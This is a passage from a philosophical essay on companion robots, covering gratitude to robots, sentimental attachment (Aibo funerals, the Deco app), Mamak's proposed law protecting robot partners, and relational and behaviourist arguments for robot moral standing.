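A better version of the argument starts from Lewis's observation that people gain a new reason to care about a benefactor. If a stranger stops to change your tyre, you gain a reason to care how he fares that does not come from the value he already had as a person. Perhaps a robot's help could similarly create a reason where there was none before, but on Lewis's account, the new reason comes from the care that the stranger showed. A robot that does not care about its owner gives her only the kind of reason she has to look after anything valuable, such as a warm pair of boots.

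Even if gratitude did create a duty to the robot, only the people it had helped would have that duty. If a man changes your tyre, you owe him thanks, but other drivers do not. The widower might therefore have a duty to his dog while the visitor who kicks it had none, and nobody would owe anything to a robot straight out of its box. Moral patients normally have a claim on everyone, including people they have never helped. Philosophers also disagree about whether gratitude creates duties even for beneficiaries. Bardsley reports Roslyn Weiss's view that a free gift creates no duty to act, but finds Samuel Bruton's arguments for such duties more convincing.

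Excessive gratitude can also be a fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Claudia Card's view that gratitude to someone who has not earned it may show servility or a lack of self-respect. A polite "thank you" to a robot dog shows neither. It would be more worrying if the widower put up with a bad product, or let its maker collect his data, because he felt indebted to the dog for its reminders.

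### Who deserves the thanks?

Suppose the widower learns that a nurse in a call centre checks his prescription every morning and presses a button that makes his robot dog speak the reminders. He would probably start to feel grateful to the nurse and think he had been thanking the wrong party. The dog behaves as it did before and is just as useful. He has only discovered that someone had him in mind, which suggests that his gratitude was meant for such a person.

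People are still involved in the work of an ordinary care robot, even though no one presses a button each morning. *Social Assistive Robots in Healthcare* (2026) argues that human caregivers, designers and institutions remain responsible for care with robots, because robots carry out functions and do not answer for what they do. It is natural to treat credit like blame, so if the manufacturer is responsible when a reminder fails, it should get some of the credit when the reminders work.

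The widower's daughter has the best claim to gratitude. If she chose the dog because she worried about his pills, she meant to benefit him in particular, acted out of goodwill, and spent her own money. A nurse who notices that a patient is anxious and fetches PARO also acts with that patient in mind. But she is doing her job, and some philosophers think people owe no gratitude for what a benefactor was obliged to do. Others disagree. Daniel Lyons thinks a swimmer may owe a lifeguard gratitude for freely taking on the job, even if not for the rescue itself.

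The engineers are a harder case, because they have never heard of the widower and the company paid them. But Bardsley's example of the polite audience suggests that people can be grateful for good conduct that was not aimed at them specifically. Mixed motives do not usually rule out gratitude either. If one engineer argued for months that the dog should speak slowly enough for people with poor hearing, an owner with poor hearing has a good reason to be grateful to her, even if he never learns her name. He has much less reason to be grateful to a company that did no more than he paid for. If nobody did more than that, he can still be glad that he did not miss a dose.

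## Sentimental attachment and love for one particular robot

The widower is glad of his robot dog's reminders, but a new dog of the same model could give them just as well, so they give him no reason to prefer the old one. He turns down the replacement and keeps the broken dog on a shelf because he is attached to that particular dog. People are similarly attached to wedding rings and old jumpers, which nobody mistakes for living beings, so philosophers' work on keepsakes is a good place to start.

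### Why an exact copy will not do

Anthony Hatzimoysis, one of the few philosophers to have written about sentimental value, gives as examples broken ivory combs and sea pebbles, which people treasure although they have no use. He thinks such things are valuable for their own sake, but is reluctant to call this "final" value because a keepsake is not the ultimate goal of anything people do. Fletcher (2008), in *On Hatzimoysis on Sentimental Value*, replies that calling a thing's value "final" only means that the thing is not valuable merely as a means.

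Fletcher (2009), in *Sentimental Value*, identifies the facts about a thing's history that can make it valuable in this way. For example, it may have belonged to a relative, friend or lover, or been a gift from one, or its owner may have acquired it during a significant experience. The value can outlast the feelings that produced it, as when someone still treasures a gift from a former partner she no longer cares about.

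This account relies on a distinction the philosopher Christine Korsgaard drew in 1983. Whether a thing is valuable for its own sake is a separate question from whether its value comes from its own qualities or from its relations to other things. In *On Sentimental Value* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Gaïa Vu Ngoc gives the example of her grandmother's necklace, which would have no sentimental value for her if she had come across it in a shop. A perfect copy would have the same stones and design, but it would not have belonged to her grandmother.

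To test the sceptical view that keepsakes are only a means to pleasant memories, Fletcher suggests asking whether an owner would swap hers for something that gave her slightly more pleasure, and whether she could reasonably regret the swap. If she wanted only pleasure from it, she should swap happily and without regret, but most people would refuse. People also cherish some keepsakes that make them sadder on the whole, such as those of a dead spouse. Fletcher doubts that any argument could conclusively refute the sceptic, but his account fits the widower well, since the broken dog on the shelf probably makes him sadder than a working one would.

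Vu Ngoc discusses Levi Tenen's view that valuing a keepsake is fitting if the owner's love or admiration for the person connected with it is warranted. This would cover the robot dog if the widower treasures it as a present from his daughter. But Vu Ngoc objects that the view leaves out souvenirs that have no connection with anyone. The dog may be one of these if he treasures it because it was there in the years after his wife died. His attachment still seems fitting, because it correctly presents the dog as the one that was there. In this respect attachment is easier to defend than empathy with the dog, which wrongly presents it as suffering.

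However, the granddaughter values the necklace for its own sake only in the sense that she does not treat it merely as a means. A moral patient matters for its own sake in a stronger sense, because people can act for its good and can wrong it. Nobody can act for the good of a necklace, and a burglar who melts it down wrongs the granddaughter, not the necklace. So the widower can be right to value his robot dog for its own sake even if nobody owes the dog anything.

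Fletcher suggests that other people still have a duty not to damage or destroy what has sentimental value for someone else, but may not have to pay for its upkeep. On this view, the widower's visitor should not kick the robot dog, but may not have to help pay for a new battery.

### Grief without empathy

A woman who drops her wedding ring down a drain may cry for days without imagining that the ring is suffering. A robot's owner often feels both grief and empathy, but either can occur without the other. Suppose a thief steals the widower's robot dog while it is switched off, and handles it gently. The widower has lost something he can never replace, though nothing about the theft would make an onlooker wince on the dog's behalf.

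The ring matters to the woman because of her husband. The robot dog can matter to the widower because of his daughter or his late wife, but it can also come to matter because of what he and the dog have done together. This complicates the comparison, because he then no longer treats the dog as a memento of somebody else.

### Funerals for Aibo

Sony's robot dog Aibo is the best-known companion robot whose maker stopped supporting it. Sony sold about 150,000 of them between 1999 and 2006. According to Satō's *Remembering AIBO*, the first 3,000 for the Japanese market sold out in 20 minutes at 250,000 yen each. Sony kept repairing Aibos after it stopped making them, but by 2014 it had run out of spare parts and ended repairs.

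Some owners turned to A-Fun, a company founded by former Sony employee Nobuyuki Norimatsu to repair old Sony equipment. The staff had no parts or design plans, and they took four months to repair their first Aibo. By the time Satō wrote about them, they had repaired 400. They could get parts only from other Aibos, and owners began to donate robots that no longer worked. Norimatsu and his colleagues wanted to pay their respects before taking the donated robots apart, so in January 2015 a Buddhist temple in Isumi, east of Tokyo, held a memorial service for 17 of them.

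More services followed, and *In Japan, a Buddhist Funeral Service for Robot Dogs* (Burch, 2018) puts the total at about 800 robots by April 2018. At that month's service, each robot wore a tag with its family's name. The Jakarta Post (2018) reports that there were 114 robots, while the anthropologists White and Katsuno report 109 in *Toward an Affective Sense of Life*. Many of the robots arrived with letters about their lives. The Inquirer quotes an owner who asked A-Fun to help other Aibos and added, "Tears rose in my eyes when I decided to say goodbye."

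The services are weak evidence that these owners regard Aibo as a being with moral standing. Japanese temples also hold them for worn-out sewing needles and for dolls, partly so that owners can let go of things they have used for years. Bungen Ōi, the priest at Isumi, told reporters that all things have a bit of soul, but he also said that Aibo is a machine without feelings that mirrors human emotions. If having a soul in this sense made something a moral patient, sewing needles would be moral patients too.

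The services were also partly playful. Ōi put pliers and circuit testers on the altar as offerings, and robots recited some of the scriptures. White and Katsuno argue that the people involved enjoyed the puzzle of a living robot and felt no need to solve it. In 2018, A-Fun's employees outnumbered the owners, so most of the people there were not mourning their own robots. It is also hard to tell from the services how many owners were attached to their Aibos. Only about one robot in 190 had been through a service, but the most devoted owners may have kept their broken dogs at home, as the widower did.

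The owners' consent to dismantling is more informative. *Engaging with the Past* (Matthes, 2013) lists common assumptions about things people value for their history, including that they are irreplaceable and demand preservation. The donors evidently felt their Aibos were irreplaceable, but they let A-Fun dismantle them so that other people's Aibos could run again. Norimatsu described the service as returning the souls to the owners, which left a machine whose parts his staff could use.

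A-Fun wronged nobody by taking the robot apart, because the owner had given permission. Without that permission, A-Fun would have wronged the owner. Even people who cry when they give up an Aibo treat the decision as theirs to make. By contrast, the owner of a healthy dog cannot make it acceptable for a vet to cut the dog up for the benefit of other dogs, because the dog has a claim of its own.

Sony did owe its customers something, because it had designed Aibo to win their affection and could foresee that some of them would be distressed when they could no longer get it repaired. It could have given plenty of warning and published its repair manuals, which would have saved A-Fun some of those four months. Sony brought out a new model in 2018, but this didn't help owners who wanted their old one back.

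### Bringing cherished objects to life

The owner of a new companion robot has no history with it. In *Deco*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by starting with things that people already loved. They first interviewed nine adults about a treasured object, and found that the objects were not all irreplaceable in the same way. Five people were attached to one particular thing and its history, such as a toy seal that had travelled between countries with its owner. One woman would have accepted another toy aubergine with the same shape and feel. For the other three, the object mainly stood for a story or for a bond with someone, such as the friend who had given it.

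Jiang and colleagues then built Deco, a phone app that turns such an object into an AI companion. The app creates a small animated character from the owner's photo of the object and her description of its history. The character chats with the owner and keeps a diary of what it supposedly did while she was out. When she points her phone's camera at the real object, speech bubbles appear beside it.

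In a laboratory test, 25 people tried both Deco and a companion they had put together from a ready-made avatar, a backstory and personality traits. They rated their emotional bond with Deco at 5.80 out of 7 on average, against 3.36 for the other companion, and 24 of them preferred Deco overall. Only Deco was linked to a physical object through the camera, so the test does not show that the object's history made the difference.

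A comparison within the study comes closer. Twelve participants had given the other companion their real memories of their treasured object, and they too felt a stronger bond with Deco. The theory of sentimental value predicts this, since a character with the right memories may still lack a connection with the object itself. But the camera was still a difference between the two companions, and the participants may have guessed which one the researchers hoped they would like.

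Two participants were exceptions. The only one who preferred the other companion had brought a blanket, which they loved but could give only three sentences of backstory. Another had a robot figurine that they had never imagined as a person, and its diary of adventures clashed with the sight of it standing still on a shelf. Both had treasured their object without imagining a character for it, which supports treating attachment and empathy as separate feelings.

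Seventeen of the participants then used Deco at home for a week, and twelve said it changed how they saw or treated the object itself. One felt guilty when she saw her soft toy alone on the bed. She told herself it was just an object, but then read a diary entry in which the character complained that she had not come to find it. So software can add something like empathy to an existing attachment within days. This is worrying because a company that wants to keep its customers subscribed could make them feel guilty for leaving.

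Another participant asked what she would do if her companion disappeared, and several wanted more time before they uninstalled the app. Jiang and colleagues helped them save their chats and diaries. These participants still had the toys they had loved before the study began, but they were about to lose the character, or at least its ability to answer.

### Body, memory and character

In *HRI ethics and type-token ambiguity*, Arnold and Scheutz describe the problem using the distinction between types and tokens from the philosophy of language. A type is a general kind, such as the word "the", and a token is a particular instance, such as one "the" printed on a page. Robots of one model are tokens of the same type, but each can acquire its own dents and record of what people have told it. Arnold and Scheutz mention Roomba owners and soldiers who wanted their damaged robot back instead of a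 copy that worked identically. They suggest that people value worn and damaged parts as evidence that this machine was present at a particular event.

A robot dog's body and memory can be separated, unlike a living dog's, so "this particular dog" may refer to several things. The table shows how much depends on which of them the widower loves.

| What happens to the robot dog | If he loves the machine that shared his house | If he loves its stored memory | If he loves the character he imagines |
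|---|---|---|---|
| An update wipes its memory | He still has it | He has lost it | It depends on whether he can go on imagining the same character |
| The maker moves its memory to a new body and scraps the old one | He has lost it | He still has it | It depends on the same thing |
| The maker copies its memory into a second body, and he keeps both | Only the original is his dog | Both have an equal claim | He can choose one or imagine twins |
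| Repairs replace most of its parts over ten years | He still has it, though perhaps less and less | He still has it | He probably still has it |

Sony's managers seem to think that a robot's identity depends on its memory. White and Katsuno report that one manager, Izumi Kawanishi, has suggested that the "essence" of the new aibo is stored on the company's servers. If so, Sony could take away somebody's robot dog without touching it, and could bring back one that a car had crushed. Arnold and Scheutz also want designers to transfer important memories when one robot replaces another. This would help someone who relies on a robot to remember her routines, but not an owner who wants the original body back.

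Sweeney holds that the fictional character makes a robot a distinct individual. Two PAROs may be identical when they leave the factory, and one becomes Snowy because its owner imagines Snowy when she holds it. This plausibly explains how people tell their robots apart, but not why they refuse copies. If the widower loved only the character, he could accept the replacement and go on imagining the same dog. Parents sometimes secretly replace a child's lost teddy with an identical one. The child goes on imagining the same character, but she may well feel cheated if she finds out years later.

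Sweeney could reply that the owner imagines a character who lives only in this body. This is probably true of many owners. But then the body's history helps to distinguish this robot from others, and the character alone is not enough.

There may be no single right answer to which of these is the real dog. Philosophers worry about similar puzzles for humans because somebody's survival seems to depend on the answer. If the robot feels nothing, the puzzle is only about what its owner treasures. A technician who can save only the dog's casing or its memory should therefore ask the widower which matters more to him, although the widower may not know until he has to decide.

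### Inga and Otto

Some people may come to love a robot as they would love a human partner. The legal scholar Kamil Mamak imagines a woman called Inga who has lived with a robot, Otto, for 40 years. They eat and watch films together and have a sexual relationship. Inga knows that Otto has no inner life. Their friends treat him as her partner and bring him presents. One evening a guest attacks Otto in front of her and destroys him so thoroughly that nobody can rebuild him or recover his data. Inga calls the police, who conclude that no crime occurred because a 40-year-old robot is worth no more than scrap.

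Otto feels nothing, so any concern Inga has for his welfare is misplaced. But she can be right that she has spent 40 years with him and that nothing could replace him. Sweeney sets aside whether this is really love, because losing Otto will hurt Inga just as much whatever philosophers call the relationship. This is reasonable, since the case for protecting her rests on the harm to her.

Mamak thinks that the guest's act should be a crime because of what Otto means to Inga, not because of anything about Otto himself. He assumes that robots are not moral patients, and compares protecting Otto to protecting a Ming vase. The law may protect the vase more strictly than a supermarket pot of the same shape, but nobody thinks that this gives the vase moral status. If Inga died, Otto would become an ordinary old robot again.

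Mamak gives three reasons why property law is not enough. First, the attack is wrong because it damages Inga's relationship, but property law treats it as the loss of some scrap metal. Second, the law may protect only property above a minimum value, and a robot loses value as it ages, just when its owner may be most attached to it. Third, the decision to complain belongs to the legal owner, which could be a leasing company with no interest in the matter.

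Mamak also argues that Polish criminal law already protects relationships with things that have no inner life. It punishes people who offend believers' feelings by publicly profaning religious objects, and no court has to decide whether a god exists. It also punishes people who profane monuments. Mamak therefore proposes making it an offence to destroy a robot that is someone's "domestic partner". The attacker would have to know about the relationship, and the state would prosecute only if the bereaved partner asked it to. In a later book chapter, Mamak still argues for criminal protection of love robots.

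The proposed law is much narrower than the argument for it. Mamak takes the term "domestic partner" from Polish case law and understands it to require emotional and physical ties and a shared home. The widower loves his robot dog and lives with it, but it is not his partner in this sense, so the law would not protect him or the owners of Aibos. A court might also have to question Inga about her sex life to establish that Otto qualified. If what matters is the harm of losing something irreplaceable, it is hard to see why the law should require physical ties or a shared home.

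### Does love justify a special law?

Sweeney agrees that the attack is despicable but opposes Mamak's law. Sweeney imagines that Inga has instead spent her life writing a book. She has given up having children and a partner for it, and all her friends know what it means to her. Tristan, who dislikes her, destroys the manuscript, and she falls into a long depression. Sweeney thinks nobody would want the criminal law to give the manuscript special protection just because Inga loved it, and asks why a beloved robot should be different.

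This is a good objection to a law that covers only robots, but Mamak could answer it by widening his law. He mentions that Polish law already allows a fine for deliberately destroying someone else's belongings that have only non-material value, such as the only photograph of their grandparents. This is a minor offence, not a crime, but it shows that legislators can protect things because of what they mean to people, without making an exception for robots. A more serious version of the offence could cover Otto, the manuscript and the widower's dog, and no court would have to decide whether any of them was a partner.

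Otto is more than a beloved object to Inga, so Sweeney also considers whether it matters that he is her significant other. In one example, Tiên has had her dog Bo for ten years and has little time for people. A freak wave sweeps Bo and a small child out to sea, and she can probably save only one of them. Sweeney says Tiên must save the child, even if she knows that nobody loves the child. Love can settle the choice between two beings of equal moral standing, as when a father saves his own child before a stranger's, but it cannot raise Bo's standing above the child's.

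Sweeney is surely right about Tiên, but Tiên's choice has little bearing on Mamak's law. When the guest attacked Otto, nobody else was in danger, and the guest could have spared Otto by not kicking him. A ban on destroying Otto is compatible with a duty to rescue a stranger from a burning house and leave Otto behind. Mamak discusses that kind of choice separately in *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human* (2021), and notes that some people say they would hesitate to sacrifice robots to save humans. Tiên's case is a warning to those people, and a problem for anyone who thinks Inga's love gives Otto moral standing, which Mamak denies.

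Love for a robot can even give strangers a reason to act. If a firefighter has time to rescue either Otto, the robot Inga loves, or an identical robot that nobody cares about, she should rescue Otto, because Inga would be heartbroken to lose him. The firefighter would not have this reason if Inga had stopped caring about Otto.

Sweeney's last objection is that it would be unfair to protect only robots that somebody loves. The unloved ones would suffer a "double blow", because nobody loves them and people may mistreat them for that reason. Protecting only loved humans or animals would be deeply unfair, since the unloved ones often need more protection. But if robots feel nothing, the law cannot be unfair to them. Similarly, the law protects only photographs that mean something to their owners, and nobody thinks this is unfair to the photographs in a junk shop.

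Sweeney also fears that a law about beloved robots would set a precedent, and that courts might one day give beloved humans more protection than others. This would be very bad, but it does not seem likely. Mamak argues for protecting Otto through Inga because Otto has no standing of his own. Humans do have standing, so his argument gives courts no reason to treat them the same way.

Mamak's law could also be unfair to lonelier people. Inga's friends can testify that Otto was her partner, but a woman who loved her robot just as much might have no witnesses, which would make the law harder for her to use. This is another reason to prefer a general offence of destroying what someone treasures, for which a few letters or photographs might be enough evidence.

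### Grief that other people refuse to acknowledge

Sweeney rejects special protection for Otto but thinks other people should recognise what Inga has lost. In another version of the story, Otto is damaged beyond repair in an accident. Inga turns to her friend Tristan, who cannot understand why she is so upset about a robot and wonders whether to buy her a new one. He means well but makes things worse. Sweeney calls Inga's experience disenfranchised grief, a term Kenneth Doka introduced in 1989 for grief that other people do not openly acknowledge or support.

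The evidence comes from other kinds of loss. Sweeney cites a review of research on people whose pets had died. Many struggled with other people's disapproval, and some hid how much they were grieving. Those with disenfranchised grief also had more symptoms of anxiety and depression. Gay men and lesbians have had similar experiences when families or colleagues refused to treat a dead partner as a partner. These findings may well extend to robots. They do not prove that disapproval causes the symptoms, however, because the people who grieve most intensely may also be the most likely to notice disapproval.

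Sympathy for Inga need not encourage a delusion. She knows that Otto had no inner life, and her friends can say that they are sorry without pretending that he suffered, as they would if she had lost the manuscript. Tristan's mistake is to think that any robot of the same model could replace Otto. The Aibo services avoid this mistake, since the tags and letters show that each robot belonged to someone in particular. The priest also says openly that the robots are machines.

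Cases are harder when the owner does have a false belief. If a patient with dementia thinks her robot seal died in pain, her carers can comfort her and take her loss seriously, but they should not confirm that it was in pain. It may be kinder to tell her, truthfully, that it is not hurting.

Recognizing this kind of grief also has practical consequences. An employer could give someone a day off after the loss of a robot companion, as some do for pets, and a company that plans to switch off its robots' servers could tell customers early enough for them to say goodbye. Such measures are not needed for every robot, since most people will feel about a broken Roomba roughly as they feel about a broken toaster.

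### Attacks motivated by prejudice

Sweeney does allow the criminal law a role in one situation. Suppose Tristan knows what Otto means to Inga and destroys Otto because he hates their relationship, believing that romantic love should be only between humans. Sweeney compares this with attacks on same-sex and mixed-race couples, which many countries now treat as hate crimes. If people who love robots became a recognised minority in need of protection, the law could treat Tristan's act as a hate crime against Inga without giving Otto any rights.

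This approach accounts for a harm that Mamak's law misses. Someone who attacks Otto out of prejudice also threatens other people who live with robots, who may start to hide their relationships. But it would not help Inga in Mamak's original story, in which the guest simply starts to misbehave. Her loss is the same whatever his motive, so a law that covers only prejudiced attacks would leave out most of what concerns Mamak.

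In Britain, a hate crime is an ordinary offence motivated by hostility to certain groups. If Otto is worth too little for his destruction to count as criminal damage, as Mamak fears, it could not be a hate crime either. Sweeney accepts that existing laws might need changing. The law would probably serve Inga best if it made destroying things that matter deeply to someone a general offence, with a heavier sentence if the attacker acted out of prejudice.

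It is also unclear whether people who love robots should count as a protected group. British law currently covers race, religion, sexual orientation, disability and transgender identity. Very few people have a robot partner today, and there is little evidence yet that others attack them for it. Sweeney's claim is about a possible future, and it is plausible if such attacks become common.

Sweeney would extend this protection to speech, so that using "robot lover" as a slur or running a website that encourages hatred of such people could be a crime. This needs more caution, because a critic who argues that companion robots exploit lonely people, or that nobody can really love a machine, might be right. People have to be free to make such arguments, even though they may hurt Inga's feelings very much.

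### Whom the attacker wrongs

In all these cases the duties are owed to people. The guest owes it to Inga not to destroy Otto, and her friends owe it to her to take her grief seriously. Sony had duties to the families who bought Aibos, and the technician owes it to the widower, not the dog, to ask before wiping a memory. Neither sentimental attachment nor love, however strong, gives the robot a claim of its own.

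Mamak says that a robot's special protection would end immediately when the person attached to it dies, but it may continue. If the widower dies and his daughter inherits the broken dog, it is something that belonged to her father and that she once gave him. Fletcher lists both facts as sources of sentimental value. A removal man who throws the dog in a skip would wrong her, even if she never liked it while her father was alive.

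There may be a reason to keep an old robot even if nobody is left who cares about it. *Irreplaceable Value* argues that artworks and historical artefacts have valuable properties that nothing else could ever have, which give people reasons to preserve them. In 2015 Japan's National Museum of Nature and Science put Aibo on its list of important historical technology. Curators might therefore have a duty to look after a few early Aibos, but they would owe that duty to the public rather than to the robots, and one well-preserved example of each model would probably be enough.

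## Can a felt relationship give a robot moral standing?

The guest who smashed Otto wronged Inga, but on Mamak's and Sweeney's views he did not wrong Otto. Some philosophers object that when people respond to a robot as they would to a living being, the response or the relationship can give them duties to the robot itself. Sweeney denies that empathy can create such duties.

### Standing that comes from the relationship

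A mother picks up her crying newborn without first working out whether he is conscious. Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel think moral life generally works in this order. Following the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, they hold that people first find themselves called on to respond to another being, and only afterwards decide what sort of being it is.

Philosophers who base moral standing on relationships have two main objections to the usual approach, which is to ask first whether an entity has some property such as sentience. The first is that nobody can properly test for sentience, because nobody can observe another being's experience directly. The second is that philosophers tend to pick properties that humans have, which biases the approach towards humans. Coeckelbergh suggests looking at how a robot appears to people within a particular relationship and society. On this view, people might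 owe some consideration to a robot that lives with a family but none to a welding robot in a car factory, because the two have different places in people's lives. These obligations would be weaker than those that go with rights.

The argument that a felt relationship gives a robot moral standing depends on the premise that people's responses create that standing. Most people assume the reverse, that an animal's pain matters before anyone responds to it and a decent person notices that it does. In *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?*, Köhler (2023) compares the relational account with a theory of colour on which a tomato is red because it looks red to normal observers in normal light. Similarly, a being would have moral standing because it strikes suitable observers, in suitable conditions, as worthy of concern.

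People respond differently to the same robot, which is an obvious problem for the relational account. The widower's robot dog means a great deal to him and nothing to his visitor. If the dog's standing for each person depends on that person's response, the visitor owes it nothing, and it loses its standing when the widower gets bored with it. The same reasoning is much worse when applied to humans. Many slave owners felt little for the people they enslaved, but this did not reduce what they owed them. Defenders of the relational account don't think standing depends on having feelings, so they also can't dismiss Sweeney's complaint about unloved robots on the grounds that robots feel nothing.

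Coeckelbergh would answer that people can criticise existing relationships, for example by comparing how they treat pigs in the meat industry with how they treat pets. This is true, but critics of factory farming usually point to what the pigs go through, which is a fact about the pigs. A defender of Coeckelbergh could add that tests based on properties also have a poor record. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) remark in *Artificial Persons* that hardly anyone doubts that pigs are sentient, yet this has not helped pigs much. But this shows only that people often ignore what they owe to pigs.

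The comparison with colour suggests a better reply. Just as a tomato is still red in a dark cupboard, an unloved being would keep its standing as long as suitable observers would respond to it. But it is hard to say who counts as suitable, as Köhler shows with the study in which children met Robovie. At the end of each session, an adult ordered the robot into a closet, and it protested that the closet was dark and lonely. Someone who watches this may well be distressed. But if she then learns that a person in another room was controlling Robovie, she will probably stop thinking that anyone has wronged the robot.

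Köhler's explanation is that her ability to read other minds misfired. Suitable observers would therefore have to be people whose mindreading works correctly, but nobody can identify them without deciding which things have minds, which is the question the relational account was meant to avoid. Köhler allows that there may be other kinds of moral regard, perhaps for a magnificent oak, that do not involve attributing a mind. But when the widower winces, the dog seems hurt to him, so his reaction does involve attributing a mind.

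### A restatement for companion AI

In *Alignment Is Not Enough*, Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) apply the relational account to regulation. They argue that nobody can verify consciousness in an artificial system, so regulators who wait for verification will ignore the relationships people already have with machines. Their framework, RELATE, has four principles: relational primacy, capability assessment, graduated standing and ecological accountability. They propose that regulators use "relational impact assessments" for products such as companion chatbots. They do not claim that any current system is conscious.

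Two of their three main cases concern harm to people. In one, a study found that users' mental health got worse after the makers of the chatbot Replika changed its personality. In the other, a family sued Character.ai after the death of a fourteen-year-old who had talked with its chatbot at length. These cases give good reasons to regulate the companies, but the reasons support duties to users and would be just as good if everyone knew that the chatbots felt nothing. In the third case, a Google engineer declared in 2022 that the language model LaMDA was sentient. This shows how convincing such a system can be, but not that he was right.

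Pasandi and Pasandi also cite an experiment in which 1,163 participants judged that an AI deserved more moral consideration if it had a physical body, helped others, made its own decisions and expressed emotions. Pasandi and Pasandi take this as support for their approach, since people evidently don't wait for proof of consciousness. But a manufacturer could use the same list to make a product more lovable, so the list is a poor guide to what people owe the product. And if a system's capabilities help determine its moral standing, its properties matter after all.

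### Empathy that benefits the person who feels it

Simon Balle bases a more modest argument on the work of the Danish philosopher and theologian K. E. Løgstrup (1905–1981). Løgstrup thought that people are naturally self-absorbed and that spontaneous responses to others can free them. He called these responses "sovereign expressions of life" and included trust, mercy and openness of speech among them. They have to come before deliberation, so someone who stops to consider whether kindness is her duty has already failed to respond as she should.

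Balle describes a friend who met two lost tourists in a small town after the restaurants had closed. She took them home for dinner before she had time to think about it, and remembers the evening as one of her best. If the tourists had been actors, or beings that behave like humans but feel nothing, her kindness would not really have helped them, but it might still have drawn her out of her preoccupation with herself. Balle thinks a robot could have the same effect, and that it is therefore acceptable for someone who responds to a robot this way to treat it as a moral patient.

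Balle deliberately draws the weak conclusion that only people who respond to a robot may treat it as a moral patient, and even they have no duty to. So the widower may treat his robot dog as a moral patient, but his visitor does not have to. Balle accepts that a robot's standing could then differ from person to person, and thinks Coeckelbergh and Gunkel have not dealt with this.

Balle's argument assumes that a benefit to the person who responds is enough to justify treating the robot as a moral patient. This benefit may be a good reason to encourage the response, but it doesn't show that anyone can wrong the robot. If the friend found out the tourists were actors, she might still be glad of the evening, but she would not think she had owed them dinner. Balle admits that Løgstrup probably would not have separated the benefit to the giver from the benefit to the receiver. Balle's argument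 therefore supports treating some robots *as if* they were moral patients, but not the claim that they are.

Trust makes this riskier, because someone who spontaneously trusts a robot, as she might trust a stranger, may be putting herself in the hands of a company that wants her data rather than a person who may care about her. Balle recognises that manufacturers could provoke empathy for such purposes, but points out that people manipulate one another's empathy too. He thinks regulators might want robots to discourage empathy if empathy for robots turned out to damage people's relationships with each other.

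### The "experiencing Other"

Quick (2022), in *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots*, argues for an actual duty. Quick distinguishes working out what someone feels, and sharing the feeling, from a more basic kind of empathy, in which people directly perceive another being as having experiences. For example, someone may just see that a crying man is sad, without inferring it. Quick's argument has four premises:

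1. People's feelings for a robot are genuine and of the same kind as their feelings for a human.
2. Perceiving something as an "experiencing Other", a being with experiences of its own, is the same kind of experience whatever that thing really is.
3. When people see an action as intentional, they see it as coming from an experiencing Other.
4. Anything people perceive as an experiencing Other is due at least minimal moral consideration.

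The first three premises describe what goes on in people, so the duty has to come from the fourth. Quick supports it with the philosopher Max Scheler's idea of brutality. Brutality means perceiving another's experience and disregarding it, so a person who mistakes a human for a log is not being brutal. In a 2008 experiment modelled on Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, participants showed compassion for a robot but still gave it the maximum voltage. On Quick's view, they failed to respect what they had perceived.

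But perceptions can mislead. In one optical illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal even after someone measures them. A person who trusts the ruler has weighed what she sees against better evidence. Likewise, the widower can keep seeing his robot dog as hurt while knowing that it isn't.

Quick considers a similar objection, that a person who fears a monster in the closet but knows it isn't there should not let the fear guide her. Quick replies that overcoming this fear is practice in courage, while overcoming the perception of a robot as an experiencing Other is practice in dehumanisation. If this is right, suppressing such perceptions may be bad for people. But a bad effect on someone's character gives her an indirect duty at most. It also isn't obvious that the effect is always bad. A trainee nurse who learns not to flinch when she puts a needle into a groaning mannequin may become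 better at treating patients.

Quick's view also has the odd consequence that someone who has never perceived a robot as an experiencing Other does nothing wrong by ignoring it, so the least sensitive people have the fewest duties to robots. Quick does not say the same about humans. Seeing a human as a log is still dehumanising, because the human really does have experiences. So a human's standing comes from facts about the human, and Quick needs to explain why a robot's standing should come from how people see it.

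### Behaviour as evidence

In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, Danaher (2020) accepts that moral status may ultimately depend on inner states such as sentience, but he argues that people can only infer these states from behaviour. He concludes that if a robot consistently behaves roughly like a being with moral status, people should give it the same status. He calls this view ethical behaviourism.

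The crucial premise is that such behaviour is sufficient evidence on its own. In one of Danaher's examples, you learn that your spouse of twenty years is an alien with a silicon-based body. They are as loving as ever, and it would be cruel to decide that they no longer matter. Danaher thinks people also use behaviour to detect fakes. If a friend limps into your office but runs down the street the next day, you may suspect that the limp was an act, because the two behaviours are inconsistent.

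To pass this test, a robot dog must do more than yelp when kicked. A living dog may limp afterwards and avoid the visitor next time, while a simple robot dog yelps and goes back to wagging its tail. The widower's dog probably fails, although Danaher thinks the threshold may be quite low and that robots may soon cross it.

One objection is that engineers can design a robot to behave in whatever way would earn it moral standing. Danaher discusses a version by Michael Hauskeller, who argues that a robot's behaviour is not evidence of anything morally significant if its programming explains that behaviour. Danaher replies that natural selection also designed humans, in a sense, and that a genetically engineered child would matter morally as much as any other child.

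This is a good reply to the view that designed beings cannot matter, but it doesn't fully answer Hauskeller. If a sensor in the robot dog triggers a recording of a yelp, we can explain the sound without supposing that the robot feels pain. Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, argues that the strongest version of Danaher's theory relies on inference to the best explanation, and that knowing what a robot is made of and how this relates to human biology is often relevant too. A vet who found a loudspeaker inside a yelping dog would have less reason to think it was in pain.

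Köhler objects that ethical behaviourism also depends on a controversial theory of mind. In a thought experiment called Blockhead, engineers list every possible input and output in a particular person's life and put the list on a chip that controls a robot. The robot behaves just like the person but only looks up its responses. If a falling boulder is about to crush one of them, Köhler thinks it is clear that you should save the person.

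Danaher can exclude Blockhead because he counts the workings of the brain as behaviour, and Blockhead's list does not work like a brain. But according to Köhler, this is convincing only if anything with the right internal workings must have a mind, as functionalists believe. On a rival theory, mental states require the right evolutionary history, so even a perfect android such as Data from *Star Trek* has none. People who accept that theory will probably deny that Data has moral standing.

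Ethical behaviourism is still the best of these arguments for a much more sophisticated robot, because it treats behaviour as evidence about the robot. It also avoids the problem of the unloved, since a robot that behaved just like a dog would have a dog's standing even if nobody liked it. But this means the argument doesn't depend on the owner's feelings.

### When a robot looks sad

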